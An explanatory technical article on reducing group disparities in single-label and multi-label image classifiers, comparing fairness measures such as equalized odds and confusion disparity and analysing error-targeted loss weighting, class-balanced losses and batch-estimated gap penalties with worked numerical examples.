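# Reweighting the loss to reduce group disparities in single-label and multi-label image classifiers

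## Image classifiers, groups and measures of disparity

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns one or more labels to a picture. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy over a whole test set, but that average can hide poor performance on particular groups. For example, a classifier that recognises hair colour almost perfectly overall may still fail on blond men because the training photographs contain few of them.

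Some remedies change the training process, which adjusts the network step by step to minimize a number called the loss. If the developer gives some images, groups or errors more weight in the loss, or adds a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, the network learns to avoid different mistakes. The change may narrow the gap by one common measure but not by another.

### From scores to a loss

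A network passes an image through a series of layers and ends with one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. In a single-label task each image belongs to exactly one class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for an image of true class $y$ is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is close to 0 when $p_y$ is near 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

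In a multi-label task an image can carry several labels at once: a street scene may contain a car, a person and a bicycle. Each score then goes through its own sigmoid, $s_k = 1/(1+e^{-z_k})$, which gives a separate probability for each label. The classifier outputs every label whose probability passes a threshold, often one half. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy summed over the labels, where $y_k$ is 1 if label $k$ is present and 0 if it is absent:

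$$-\sum_{k} \bigl( y_k \log s_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-s_k) \bigr)$$

Suppose the raw scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog. Sigmoids turn the same scores into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which need not sum to 1. If the picture contains a cat and a dog but no bird, the three labels contribute 0.13, 0.31 and 0.69 to the loss, so most of the loss comes from the bird label, whose probability is 0.50.

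The two losses also have different gradients with respect to the scores. Under the softmax, the gradient raises the true class's score by as much as it lowers all the others combined, so raising the score for dog means lowering the others. Under the sigmoids, the gradient for each score depends on that label alone. The labels still share the earlier layers of the network, so a change made for one can affect another, but their probabilities do not have to add up to a fixed total.

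Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average of these losses with every image counted equally. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further, usually for a shorter time. In *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization*, Zhong, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained deep neural networks (DNNs) for 300 passes through one dataset and then fine-tuned them for 60 more. In some runs, they fine-tuned with an error-targeted loss that adds weight to images the network currently confuses. They also fine-tuned a copy with the ordinary loss, which is a fairer baseline than the network before fine-tuning because extra training can change a network's errors whatever the weights.

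Zhong and colleagues use "regularization" in their title in a broad sense that they take from Goodfellow and colleagues, to mean anything that makes training prefer some solutions to others. A weighted loss is regularization in this sense, but not in the narrower sense in which the word is often used, a penalty on large network parameters that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely.

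### Scoring a classifier as a whole

In a single-label task, accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the true one. Accuracy works less well in a multi-label task because most images contain only a few of the possible objects, so a classifier that never predicted any object would still get most labels right.

Multi-label studies usually report mean average precision (mAP). To calculate average precision for one label, the test images are ranked from the highest score to the lowest. For each image that truly has the label, the calculation takes the share of images up to and including it that have the label. The average precision is the mean of those shares. If three images contain skis and they rank first, second and fifth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all labels.

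Medical studies more often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a random image with the label scores higher than a random image without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Both mAP and AUC depend only on the order of the images within each label. Halving every probability for "skis" changes neither, but it may push many images below the threshold. A classifier's decisions, and the disparities in them, can therefore change a lot while mAP stays the same.

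### What counts as a group

A group is a set of images to be compared with another set. Groups are often defined by a demographic attribute, such as the gender or ethnicity of the person shown. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by combining an attribute with the label. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A network that relies on the background can do well on average but fails on this group.

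In other studies the groups are object classes. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) treats the ten classes of CIFAR-10 both as the thing to predict and as the groups. (It also describes CIFAR-10 as multi-label, although each image has just one class; the usual word for a single-label task with more than two classes is "multi-class".)

The studies of weighted losses draw mainly on eight datasets.

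| Dataset | Contents | Task | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes of 6,000 | Single-label | Object classes |
| CIFAR-100 | As many pictures of the same size, in 100 classes of 600 | Single-label | Object classes |
| COCO | About 120,000 everyday scenes with 80 object labels | Multi-label | Object classes |
| COCO with gender labels | COCO with the label "person" split into "man" and "woman" | Multi-label | Men and women |
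| CelebA | Over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels such as hair colour | Single-label if a study predicts one attribute, multi-label if it predicts several | Gender, often combined with the label |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 photographs of faces with age, gender and ethnicity | Single-label | Ethnicity or gender |
| Waterbirds | Birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds | Single-label | Bird type combined with background |
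| MIMIC-CXR | Several hundred thousand chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, labelled for findings such as pneumonia | Multi-label | Patients' sex, age or race |

### Comparing error rates between groups

The best-known criterion is equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced. Write $Y$ for the truth, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group. With two groups and a yes-or-no label, a classifier satisfies equalized odds if

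$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

For $y=1$, the two sides are true positive rates, the proportion of images with the label for which the classifier predicts it. For $y=0$, they are false positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires only equal true positive rates. A perfect classifier always meets both conditions, but it may not meet the rival criterion of demographic parity, which requires the classifier to predict the label equally often in each group even if the label is more common in one of them.

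Equalized odds is either met or not, so studies that report a number measure how far a classifier is from meeting it. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, subtracts the lowest false positive rate in any group from the highest, and does the same for false negative rates, which works for any number of groups. Studies that report a single figure use either the larger of the two gaps or their average, so "equalized odds" values from different works may not be comparable.

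With more than two classes there are many ways to be wrong. Jung, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, use the difference of conditional accuracy. For each true class, take the largest gap in accuracy between any two groups, then average over the classes:

$$\Delta_{\text{DCA}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y} \max_{a,a'} \bigl| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a', Y=y) \bigr|$$

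With two classes, the difference of conditional accuracy is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. With more classes, it is less demanding than equalized odds because it ignores which wrong class the classifier predicts. Suppose a face classifier predicts the correct age group for 80% of people in their thirties in each of two ethnic groups, but its errors all overestimate age in one group and all underestimate it in the other. The difference of conditional accuracy for that class is zero, but the classifier violates the general form of equalized odds, which requires the distribution of predictions for each true class to be the same in both groups.

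Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. Unlike a gap, it does not compare one group's accuracy with another's. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. As a target, worst-group accuracy has one clear advantage over a gap, because nobody can improve it by making the classifier worse for the group it serves best. But it can rise without narrowing the gap if every group gains equally. Studies usually report it alongside average accuracy, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still does so for Waterbirds and CelebA.

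### Gender in a multi-label task

All these measures treat an image's group as known independently of the classifier. In COCO with gender labels, the classifier predicts "man" and "woman" along with the other labels, so it can also get the group wrong.

The early example is Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. COCO did not distinguish men from women, so they took gender from the five captions that accompany each image, dropped images whose captions mentioned both, and kept the 66 objects that appear often enough with people. For each object they computed the share of its images that show a man, first in the training data and then in the predictions of a trained model on new images:

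$$b(\text{object}, \text{man}) = \frac{c(\text{object}, \text{man})}{c(\text{object}, \text{man}) + c(\text{object}, \text{woman})}$$

where $c$ counts images. The training data leaned towards men for 86.6% of the objects. The model exaggerated whatever lean it had learned from, by 0.036 on average, and by 0.081 for the objects with the strongest lean. Keyboards and computer mice moved towards men by more than 0.1 each, while knives, forks and spoons, which already leaned towards women, moved further that way.

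The shopping example in the title "Men Also Like Shopping" and the much-quoted finding about cooking come from a separate task, in which a model names the activity in a picture and who is doing it, though later papers sometimes cite them as multi-label results. Zhao and colleagues also measured how often labels occur together, which is not an error rate. If the predicted share of men among keyboard images rises, the model may be labelling women as men or missing the keyboards next to women, and the ratio alone doesn't show which. Their remedy also left the loss unchanged and instead adjusted the predictions afterwards to keep the ratios near those of the training data.

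### Confusion between classes

*Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* (Tian, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) measures disparity by errors rather than ratios. Zhong and colleagues later restated the paper's definitions and tried to repair the errors it describes.

Type 1 confusion belongs to single-label tasks. It is the average of two error rates, the share of B images that the classifier labels A and the share of A images that it labels B:

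$$\text{type1conf}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl( P(A \mid B) + P(B \mid A) \bigr)$$

In one CIFAR-10 classifier that Zhong and colleagues examined, the confusion between cat and dog was 0.081, and the next highest for any pair was 0.025. Every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of images, so a shortage of cat or dog images cannot be the cause, and weights that only compensate for rare classes would change nothing.

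Type 2 confusion is the multi-label version. It occurs when an image contains one of two objects and the classifier predicts both, as when it sees a keyboard and adds a mouse that is not there:

$$\text{type2conf}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl( P(A \text{ and } B \text{ predicted} \mid \text{only } A \text{ present}) + P(A \text{ and } B \text{ predicted} \mid \text{only } B \text{ present}) \bigr)$$

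Both works mainly use the term in that sense, but each also paraphrases it as the chance of predicting one object while predicting the other, which would give a different denominator.

Confusion disparity compares two such confusions that share a third class, C:

$$\text{cd}(A,B,C) = \bigl| \text{error}(A,C) - \text{error}(B,C) \bigr|$$

where the error is type 1 or type 2 confusion, depending on the task. Tian and colleagues average this over every possible third class and call a pair of classes biased if its average lies more than one standard deviation above the mean for all pairs. The cut-off is relative, so even a very good classifier will usually have some "biased" pairs.

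Tian and colleagues built a tool, DeepInspect, to find such pairs without labelled images. It records how often each neuron is active for each predicted class and compares those profiles. Its bias scores correlated with the true disparities at 0.76 on COCO and 0.62 on CIFAR-10. In COCO with gender labels, it found women on skis, snowboards and surfboards whom the classifier labelled as men. Tian and colleagues also tried a repair that requires new pictures but no loss weights. They added 105 pictures showing commonly confused objects on their own and retrained the classifier, and the confusion between baseball bat and baseball glove fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

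The word "bias" covers very different things in this work. Tian and colleagues suggest that class membership can serve as the sensitive attribute, and the formula accepts any three classes. One of the highest disparities they found in ImageNet, a large single-label dataset, was between Eskimo dogs and rapeseed with respect to Siberian huskies. The classifier confuses the two dogs because they look alike, and it does not mistake a field of rapeseed for a husky. For CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues use dog, cat and bird, and they picked the third class at random from those that gave a disparity above zero. Nobody is treated unfairly if a classifier confuses dogs with cats more than with birds. Their CIFAR-100 triplet consists of people (woman, girl and boy), but the measure still compares how easily the classifier confuses the classes it has to tell apart. Only man, woman and skis, in COCO with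 gender labels, comes close to the ordinary meaning of bias, because the classifier treats people differently by gender when a particular object is in the picture.

### Two measures, two verdicts

Even in that case, one classifier can have the smaller disparity by confusion disparity and the larger by equalized odds. The table gives invented counts for two classifiers on 400 imaginary test images. Each image shows one man or one woman, with or without skis, and there are 100 images of each of the four kinds.

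| Images (100 of each kind) | Prediction | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with skis | Skis | 90 | 95 |
| Man with skis | Skis and woman | 5 | 5 |
| Woman with skis | Skis | 90 | 60 |
| Woman with skis | Skis and man | 40 | 5 |
| Man without skis | Skis and man | 10 | 10 |
| Woman without skis | Skis and woman | 10 | 10 |

Neither classifier predicts skis in any further images without them.

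Two classifiers illustrate equalized odds for the label "skis", with men and women as the groups. The first detects skis in 90% of the images that contain them and wrongly predicts them in 10% of the images that don't, for both men and women, so its gap is zero. The second detects skis in 95% of the images of men with skis and 60% of the images of women with skis. Its false positive rates are the same for both groups, so its gap is 0.35.

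Confusion disparity compares the man–skis confusion with the woman–skis confusion. The man–skis confusion is measured on images with a man and no skis, and on images with skis and no man, which here show women on skis. For the first classifier, the man–skis confusion is the average of 10/100 and 40/100, or 0.25, and the woman–skis confusion is the average of 10/100 and 5/100, or 0.075. The confusion disparity is the difference, 0.175. For the second classifier, both confusions are 0.075, so the disparity is zero.

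The first classifier passes on equalized odds and fails on confusion disparity, and the second does the reverse. The first often labels women on skis as men, an error that an audit of the "skis" label does not measure. The second misses women's skis, but type 2 confusion counts only objects that the classifier wrongly adds. The measures disagree partly because they are applied to different labels. The first classifier would also fail on equalized odds for the label "man", with the presence of skis as the group, provided it labels women as men less often when no skis are present.

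Averaging the error rates in the two directions can also hide a difference between them. Rates of 0.20 and zero give the same confusion as 0.10 and 0.10. A classifier that never predicted skis would score zero, the best possible score, on both measures. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about constant predictions and equalized odds. A disparity is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy or mAP.

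Researchers in face recognition, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, have had longer to look for a single adequate measure of fairness. According to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded that no existing metric covers every aspect of fairness. The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, requires error rates for each group and, as *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes, prescribes no single fairness score. Publishing the rates for each group at least lets readers calculate whichever gap matters for their use.

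## Adding weight to the errors behind a disparity

Confusion disparity depends on a few specific mistakes, such as labelling a woman on skis as a man. A developer can try to reduce it by giving those mistakes more weight than others in the training loss. The error-targeted loss of Zhong and colleagues adds a second term to the ordinary loss, computed only on images where the network currently makes the targeted mistakes.

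The method repairs a trained network, so the developer first chooses which errors to repair. Zhong and colleagues chose theirs with DeepInspect, a tool that Tian and colleagues built to find confused classes. On COCO, they chose person and bus, the most confused pair. On COCO with gender labels, they chose woman and handbag, even though this was not the most confused pair, because they were interested in gender-related errors.

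### The loss for a confused pair

Take cat and dog in a single-label task. The network $f$ classifies a training image $x$ whose true class is $y$. The image belongs to the confused set $S_{AB}$ if its true class is one of the pair and the network predicts the other:

$$S_{AB} = \{(x,y) : y \in \{A,B\},\ f(x) \in \{A,B\},\ f(x) \neq y\}$$

A cat labelled as a dog is in the set. A cat labelled as a frog is not, although the network is just as wrong about it. Fine-tuning then minimises

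$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] + (1-\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_{S_{AB}}[\ell]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one image, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}$ is its average over all training images and $\mathbb{E}_{S_{AB}}$ is its average over the confused set. The mixing parameter $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhong and colleagues chose it by trying five values from 0.1 to 0.9. At $\rho = 1$ the second term vanishes, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller $\rho$ gives a stronger correction.

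Since $f$ is the network being trained, the set changes during training. An image leaves the set once the network classifies it correctly and enters if the network starts to misclassify it.

This definition compares one predicted class with one true class, so it only fits single-label tasks. Zhong and colleagues give no separate version for multi-label tasks. Based on their measure of type 2 confusion, the obvious counterpart would be to add weight to images that contain exactly one of the two objects but for which the network predicts both. For example, a photograph of a person with no bus would get extra weight if the network predicted both. The weight applies to the image's whole loss, summed over all 80 labels, but labels that the network already predicts confidently and correctly contribute little to that sum.

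To repair several pairs at once, Zhong and colleagues add one term for each pair and divide their sum by the number of pairs.

### How much a confused image counts

The extra weight a confused image gets depends on $\rho$, on how many confused images there are, and on a detail of the formula that Zhong and colleagues leave unclear.

Suppose there are 100 training images and the network confuses 5 of them. At $\rho = 0.9$, the ordinary term gives every image a weight of $0.9/100 = 0.009$. If the second term is a true average, it divides the remaining 0.1 among the 5 confused images, which adds 0.02 to each. A confused image then has a weight of 0.029, about 3.2 times that of any other image. At $\rho = 0.1$, the ordinary term gives each image 0.001 and the second term adds 0.18 to each confused image, so a confused image counts 181 times as much as any other image.

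The formula as printed gives much smaller numbers. Zhong and colleagues write the second term as an expectation, which is normally a true average, but they define its probability density as the original density for confused images and zero for all others. This density adds up to the share of confused images, here 0.05, instead of 1. If the second term uses this density unchanged, it sums the losses of the 5 confused images and divides by 100, which adds only 0.001 to each confused image's weight at $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.009 at $\rho = 0.1$.

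| $\rho$ | Relative weight of a confused image, true average | Relative weight, density as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 181 | 10 |

With the printed density, the ratio is $1/\rho$ however few errors remain. With a true average, it is $1 + \frac{1-\rho}{\rho q}$, where $q$ is the share of images that the network confuses. This ratio grows as the repair succeeds, because fewer confused images share the whole of the second term. If only 1 image in 100 is still confused, it counts 12 times as much as one that is not confused at $\rho = 0.9$, and 901 times as much at $\rho = 0.1$. If no confused images are left, the average is undefined and the program has to skip the term.

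It is unclear which version Zhong and colleagues ran. Tian, one of those colleagues, prints the same density in an earlier doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (2021), which leaves the question open. The thesis also swaps the two coefficients, so its 0.4 corresponds to $\rho = 0.6$ in the later paper.

The experiments suggest that a true average is more likely than the printed density. Zhong and colleagues also tried plain oversampling, and in its strongest setting every cat and dog image counted ten times as much as an image of another class. One CIFAR-10 network still reached 91% accuracy with that setting, but it fell to 10%, no better than guessing, with the error-targeted loss at $\rho = 0.1$. Under the printed density, $\rho = 0.1$ would also mean a factor of ten, applied to only some of the cat and dog images, and it would be odd for this milder change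 to do so much more damage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training on a changing set of current mistakes could be unstable for other reasons.

### From a pair to a triplet

To reduce a confusion disparity, Zhong and colleagues use two added terms, one for the pair A and C and one for the pair B and C:

$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] + (1-\rho)\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{S_{AC}}[\ell] + \mathbb{E}_{S_{BC}}[\ell]\bigr)$$

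This loss does not halve the added part, so the same $\rho$ puts more total weight on errors than in the loss for a single pair. Errors between A and B get no extra weight and count only in the ordinary term. For example, if A is dog, B is cat and C is bird, the loss adds weight to dogs and cats confused with birds, but not to dogs confused with cats, which is far more common.

More importantly, this formula has no term for the difference between the two confusions. Each added term pushes down its own confusion, and the disparity falls only if the larger confusion falls by more than the smaller one. In the invented example of men and women with and without skis, the first classifier had a man–skis confusion of 0.25 and a woman–skis confusion of 0.075. By this loss, each of the following outcomes would be progress on both pairs.

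| Outcome of fine-tuning | Man–skis confusion | Woman–skis confusion | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Both fall by half | 0.125 | 0.0375 | 0.0875 |
| Both fall by 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The larger falls by 0.025, the smaller to zero | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |

There is still some reason to expect the disparity to fall, because the pair confused more often has more errors to correct. If fine-tuning removes the same share of errors from both pairs, the disparity shrinks by that share too. But a true average works against this because it gives each pair the same total extra weight, so each error counts for more in the pair with fewer errors. Suppose 4 of 100 images are confused between A and C and 1 between B and C. At $\rho = 0.9$, each of the 4 counts 3.8 times as much as an ordinary image, and the single one counts 12 times as much. The printed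 density would give all 5 the same weight.

Sometimes the smaller confusion is so close to zero that the problem doesn't arise. For the COCO triplet of person, clock and bus, the original network had a disparity of 0.2366 and a person–bus confusion of 0.2381, so its clock–bus confusion was only about 0.0015. Reducing the "bias" between persons and clocks then practically amounts to reducing the confusion between persons and buses, and success at this is little evidence that the triplet loss can bring two substantial confusions closer together.

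### Four related methods

Zhong and colleagues compared the error-targeted loss with four other repairs, which act at different points between the input image and the loss. They did not know in advance which would work best, and some developers cannot retrain the network or do not have its training images.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Error-targeted loss (w-loss) | The weight of images that the network now confuses | Training images and fine-tuning |
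| Oversampling (w-aug) | How often the chosen classes appear in training | Training images and fine-tuning |
| Weighted batch normalisation (w-bn) | The statistics that rescale signals inside the network | Training images, fine-tuning, and a network with batch normalisation layers |
| Output scaling (w-os) | The final probabilities | The network's outputs only |
| Centroid distance (w-dbr) | The loss, through a term for the distance between classes inside the network | Training images and fine-tuning |

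Oversampling shows the network more images of the chosen classes, whether or not it already classifies them correctly. In CIFAR-10, cats and dogs make up 20% of the training images. If the other eight classes appear half as often, that share rises to 33%, and if they appear a tenth as often, it rises to 71%. Tian expected oversampling to help where two classes look alike, because the network gets more practice at telling them apart. In a multi-label task, it may make the errors worse if the confusion arises because two objects often appear together. For example, more images of people and buses can strengthen the association that caused the error.

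Weighted batch normalisation works on a standard component of image networks. A batch normalisation layer takes the signals that a batch of images produces at one point in the network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In the weighted version, the network also processes a second batch that contains only the chosen classes, and the layer blends the statistics of the two. For the mean, with a blending weight $w$, Tian's version is

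$$\hat{E} = (1-w)\,E[x] + w\,E[x_{\text{target}}]$$

and the variance follows the same rule. The second batch affects only these statistics, and its own loss plays no part in training, since otherwise the method would partly duplicate oversampling. Zhong and colleagues found that blending shrinks the region of images that the network assigns to the chosen classes. An ambiguous cat that the network used to label as a dog may now come out as a frog. The cat–dog confusion falls, although the network is still wrong about the image.

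Output scaling has a similar effect without any training. In a single-label task, whenever the network predicts one of the chosen classes, the method multiplies the probabilities of those classes by a constant below 1. Suppose the chosen classes are cat and dog, and the network gives an image 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for frog. A constant of 0.3 reduces the first two to 0.135 and 0.12, so the prediction becomes frog. This makes a correct prediction wrong if the image shows a cat, and only replaces one wrong prediction with another if it shows a dog. On CIFAR-10, Zhong and colleagues found that both output scaling and weighted batch normalisation made the network confuse cats and dogs with other classes more often.

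Moving errors around like this can still be worthwhile when one error is much worse than the rest. Zhong and colleagues give the example of Google's photo app, which labelled two dark-skinned people as gorillas. A developer would accept more confusion between breeds of dog to prevent that mistake.

The multi-label version of output scaling can lower confusion without making the predictions more accurate. When the network predicts both chosen objects in an image, the method multiplies both probabilities by the constant. If the classifier predicts a label when its probability exceeds one half, a constant of 0.5 removes both labels from every such image, because no probability exceeds 1. Type 2 confusion is then zero by construction, and Zhong and colleagues report zero for person and bus at that setting. But photographs that do show a person and a bus would also lose both labels. The mAP, which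 doesn't depend on the threshold, falls only from 0.6604 to 0.6599.

The centroid method comes from Tian (2020), in *Repairing Confusion and Bias Errors for DNN-Based Image Classifiers*. It builds on DeepInspect, which finds confused classes by counting how often each neuron is active. Training cannot use such counts, because a tiny change in the network usually leaves a count unchanged and so gives no direction in which to improve. Tian therefore replaced the count with each neuron's average output over the images of a class. The list of these averages is the centroid of the class, and $D(A,B)$ is the distance between two centroids. With a constant $\lambda$ that sets the strength, the losses for a pair and a triplet are

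$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] - \lambda\, D(A,B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell] + \lambda\, \bigl| D(A,C) - D(B,C) \bigr|$$

The loss for a pair rewards the network for moving the two classes apart. In Tian's first test on CIFAR-10, it reduced the cat–dog confusion from 0.064 to 0.055, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.2%. The formula doesn't limit the distance between the classes, so a large $\lambda$ can reward the network for inflating its internal signals even when this worsens classification.

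Of the five repairs, only the triplet loss directly penalises a difference. It compares distances as a proxy for errors, and it is equally low whether A and B are both far from C or both close to it. Distance can also be a poor proxy. When Zhong and colleagues used the pair version of the loss to separate woman from handbag, the confusion between them rose from 0.039 to 0.073.

### Weighting rare classes instead

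Reweighting is better known as a remedy for classes with too few images. A common rule weights each class by one over its number of images, but it performs poorly when some classes are hundreds of times larger than others. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that the rule overstates the advantage of large classes because many images in those classes are near-duplicates.

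Their model assumes that a class contains $N$ distinct kinds of image. If the first $n-1$ images cover $E_{n-1}$ of them, the next image repeats something already covered with probability $E_{n-1}/N$ and adds one new kind otherwise. The expected coverage is therefore $E_n = 1 + \beta E_{n-1}$, with $\beta = (N-1)/N$, which works out as

$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

Cui and colleagues call this the effective number of samples and multiply each image's loss by $1/E_n$ for its class. They use one $\beta$ for all classes in a dataset because they have no good way to estimate $N$ for each. At $\beta = 0$ every class has the same weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach the common rule. If two classes have 5,000 and 50 images, the common rule gives an image from the small class 100 times the weight of one from the large class. With $\beta = 0.999$, the effective numbers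 are about 993 and 49, so an image from the small class gets about 20 times the weight.

The class-balanced loss sets its weights by class size alone, not by the network's mistakes. On CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size, it is therefore the same as ordinary training. On COCO, it and the error-targeted loss can have opposite effects. "Person" is the most common label, so a scheme that favours rare labels would give it the least weight, while the error-targeted loss adds weight to images in which the network confuses a person with a bus.

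Zhong and colleagues did not compare their methods with existing remedies for imbalance because, they argued, oversampling, output scaling and the error-targeted loss already adapt those remedies. The comparison would have been pointless for CIFAR-10 but informative for COCO, where the labels differ greatly in frequency. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement a simpler correction for rare labels would have achieved.

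Cui and colleagues also distinguish their approach from losses that favour difficult images. The best known of these, focal loss, reduces an image's weight as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. The most difficult images may be the ones with wrong labels, which is also a problem for the error-targeted loss. A dog mislabelled as a cat stays in the confused set for as long as the network correctly classifies it as a dog, and if the second term is a true average, the image's weight grows as the network resolves the genuine errors. This is a risk in COCO with gender labels because the labels come from captions, and a caption writer may have guessed wrongly about a distant figure in ski clothes.

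### Editing the network directly

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and modify selected parameters of the trained network. *AIREPAIR* (2022) presents a platform that runs different repair tools on the same network so that developers can compare them fairly, and evaluates the platform with three existing tools.

*FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) changes a network's parameters directly to reduce disparities between demographic groups. The method divides images held out from training into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then looks for the parameters that contribute most to unfair treatment, judging each by its effect on the network's output and by the gradient of the loss. In a second stage, it adjusts only those parameters. Openja and colleagues report that, on four datasets of face photographs, including UTKFace and CelebA, the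 method improved fairness more consistently than earlier repair methods while preserving accuracy. The results were worse when they left fairness out of either stage.

Unlike the error-targeted loss, FairFLRep uses measures that compare demographic groups, such as equalized odds, so it addresses the disparity itself, but it requires a group label for each image in the repair set. Its definitions also assume a yes-or-no label and two groups, as in testing whether a classifier recognises smiles equally well in men and women. They do not cover the 80 labels of COCO, or a classifier that must predict "man", "woman" and "skis" in the same picture.

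## Penalising the gap between groups, and how this becomes reweighting

The error-targeted loss has no term for the disparity itself. A gap penalty adds one, and training then minimises

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training.

Error rates cannot enter this formula directly, because they are counts of decisions and training cannot follow a count. Developers therefore replace each decision with the probability behind it. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested a penalty of this kind for equal opportunity. For a label such as "blond hair", it averages the network's probability $s(x)$ over the blond men and over the blond women, and squares the difference:

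$$\text{gap} = \Bigl( \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{\text{blond men}} s(x) - \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{\text{blond women}} s(x) \Bigr)^2$$

If the averages are 0.7 for men and 0.9 for women, the penalty is 0.04.

Probabilities are an imperfect substitute for decisions, because the penalty can shrink while every decision stays the same. If training moves every probability halfway towards 0.5, the averages become 0.6 and 0.7 and the penalty falls to 0.01, but each image stays on the same side of the threshold. *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors* (Hänel, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes this effect and points out that the ordinary loss counteracts it. For an image that has the label, the ordinary loss rises from 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.36 at 0.7. This increase matters less when $\lambda$ is larger. Moving the probabilities towards 0.5 may help an overconfident network, by bringing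 them closer to how often it is right, but it harms a network whose probabilities were already accurate.

### Estimating the gap from a batch

Hänel and colleagues turned three criteria into penalties that work for any number of classes and groups. For demographic parity, they compare how often the network predicts class $k$ in group $a$ with how often it predicts that class overall. For equalized odds, they make the same comparison separately for each true class $y$:

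$$\text{gap}_{\text{DP}} = \sum_{k,a} \bigl[ P(\hat{Y}=k \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=k) \bigr]^2$$

$$\text{gap}_{\text{EO}} = \sum_{k,y,a} \bigl[ P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y, A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y) \bigr]^2$$

The third penalty uses intersection-over-union. For one class, this is the number of images where both the prediction and the true label are that class, divided by the number where at least one is. If 20 people smile, and the classifier predicts 20 smiles and gets 15 right, the value is 15/25, or 0.6. Missed smiles and false alarms both lower the value, but correctly rejected images do not raise it, so it stays informative when a class is rare. Hänel and colleagues average it over the classes and penalise the squared difference between each group's average and the overall average.

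A perfect classifier has no penalty under equalized odds or intersection-over-union. A demographic parity penalty works against accuracy even for a perfect classifier, unless the label is equally common in every group.

Training processes images in small batches, and computing the gap over the whole training set at every step would be slow, so Hänel and colleagues compute it on each batch. With a yes-or-no label and two groups, they need to estimate only eight probabilities, one for each combination of prediction, true label and group. They assume that a reasonably sized batch is enough for this.

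Small batches make the estimate of the gap noisy. Suppose a batch contains eight smiling men and eight smiling women, and the network detects 80% of smiles in both groups, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The true gap is zero, but the difference between the two rates in the batch has a standard deviation of 0.2. The squared difference therefore averages 0.04, as much as a real gap of 0.2 would contribute. With 800 smiling people in each group, the standard deviation would be 0.02. Much of the penalty on a small batch is therefore due to chance, and it averages above zero even when the network treats both groups alike.

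Rare combinations cause a further problem. By Jung and colleagues' count, 336 of the roughly 22,000 photographs in UTKFace show Black people under 20. A random batch of 64 contains one such photograph on average, and 37% of batches contain none. The equalized odds penalty then has no estimate for that group, or one based on a single face.

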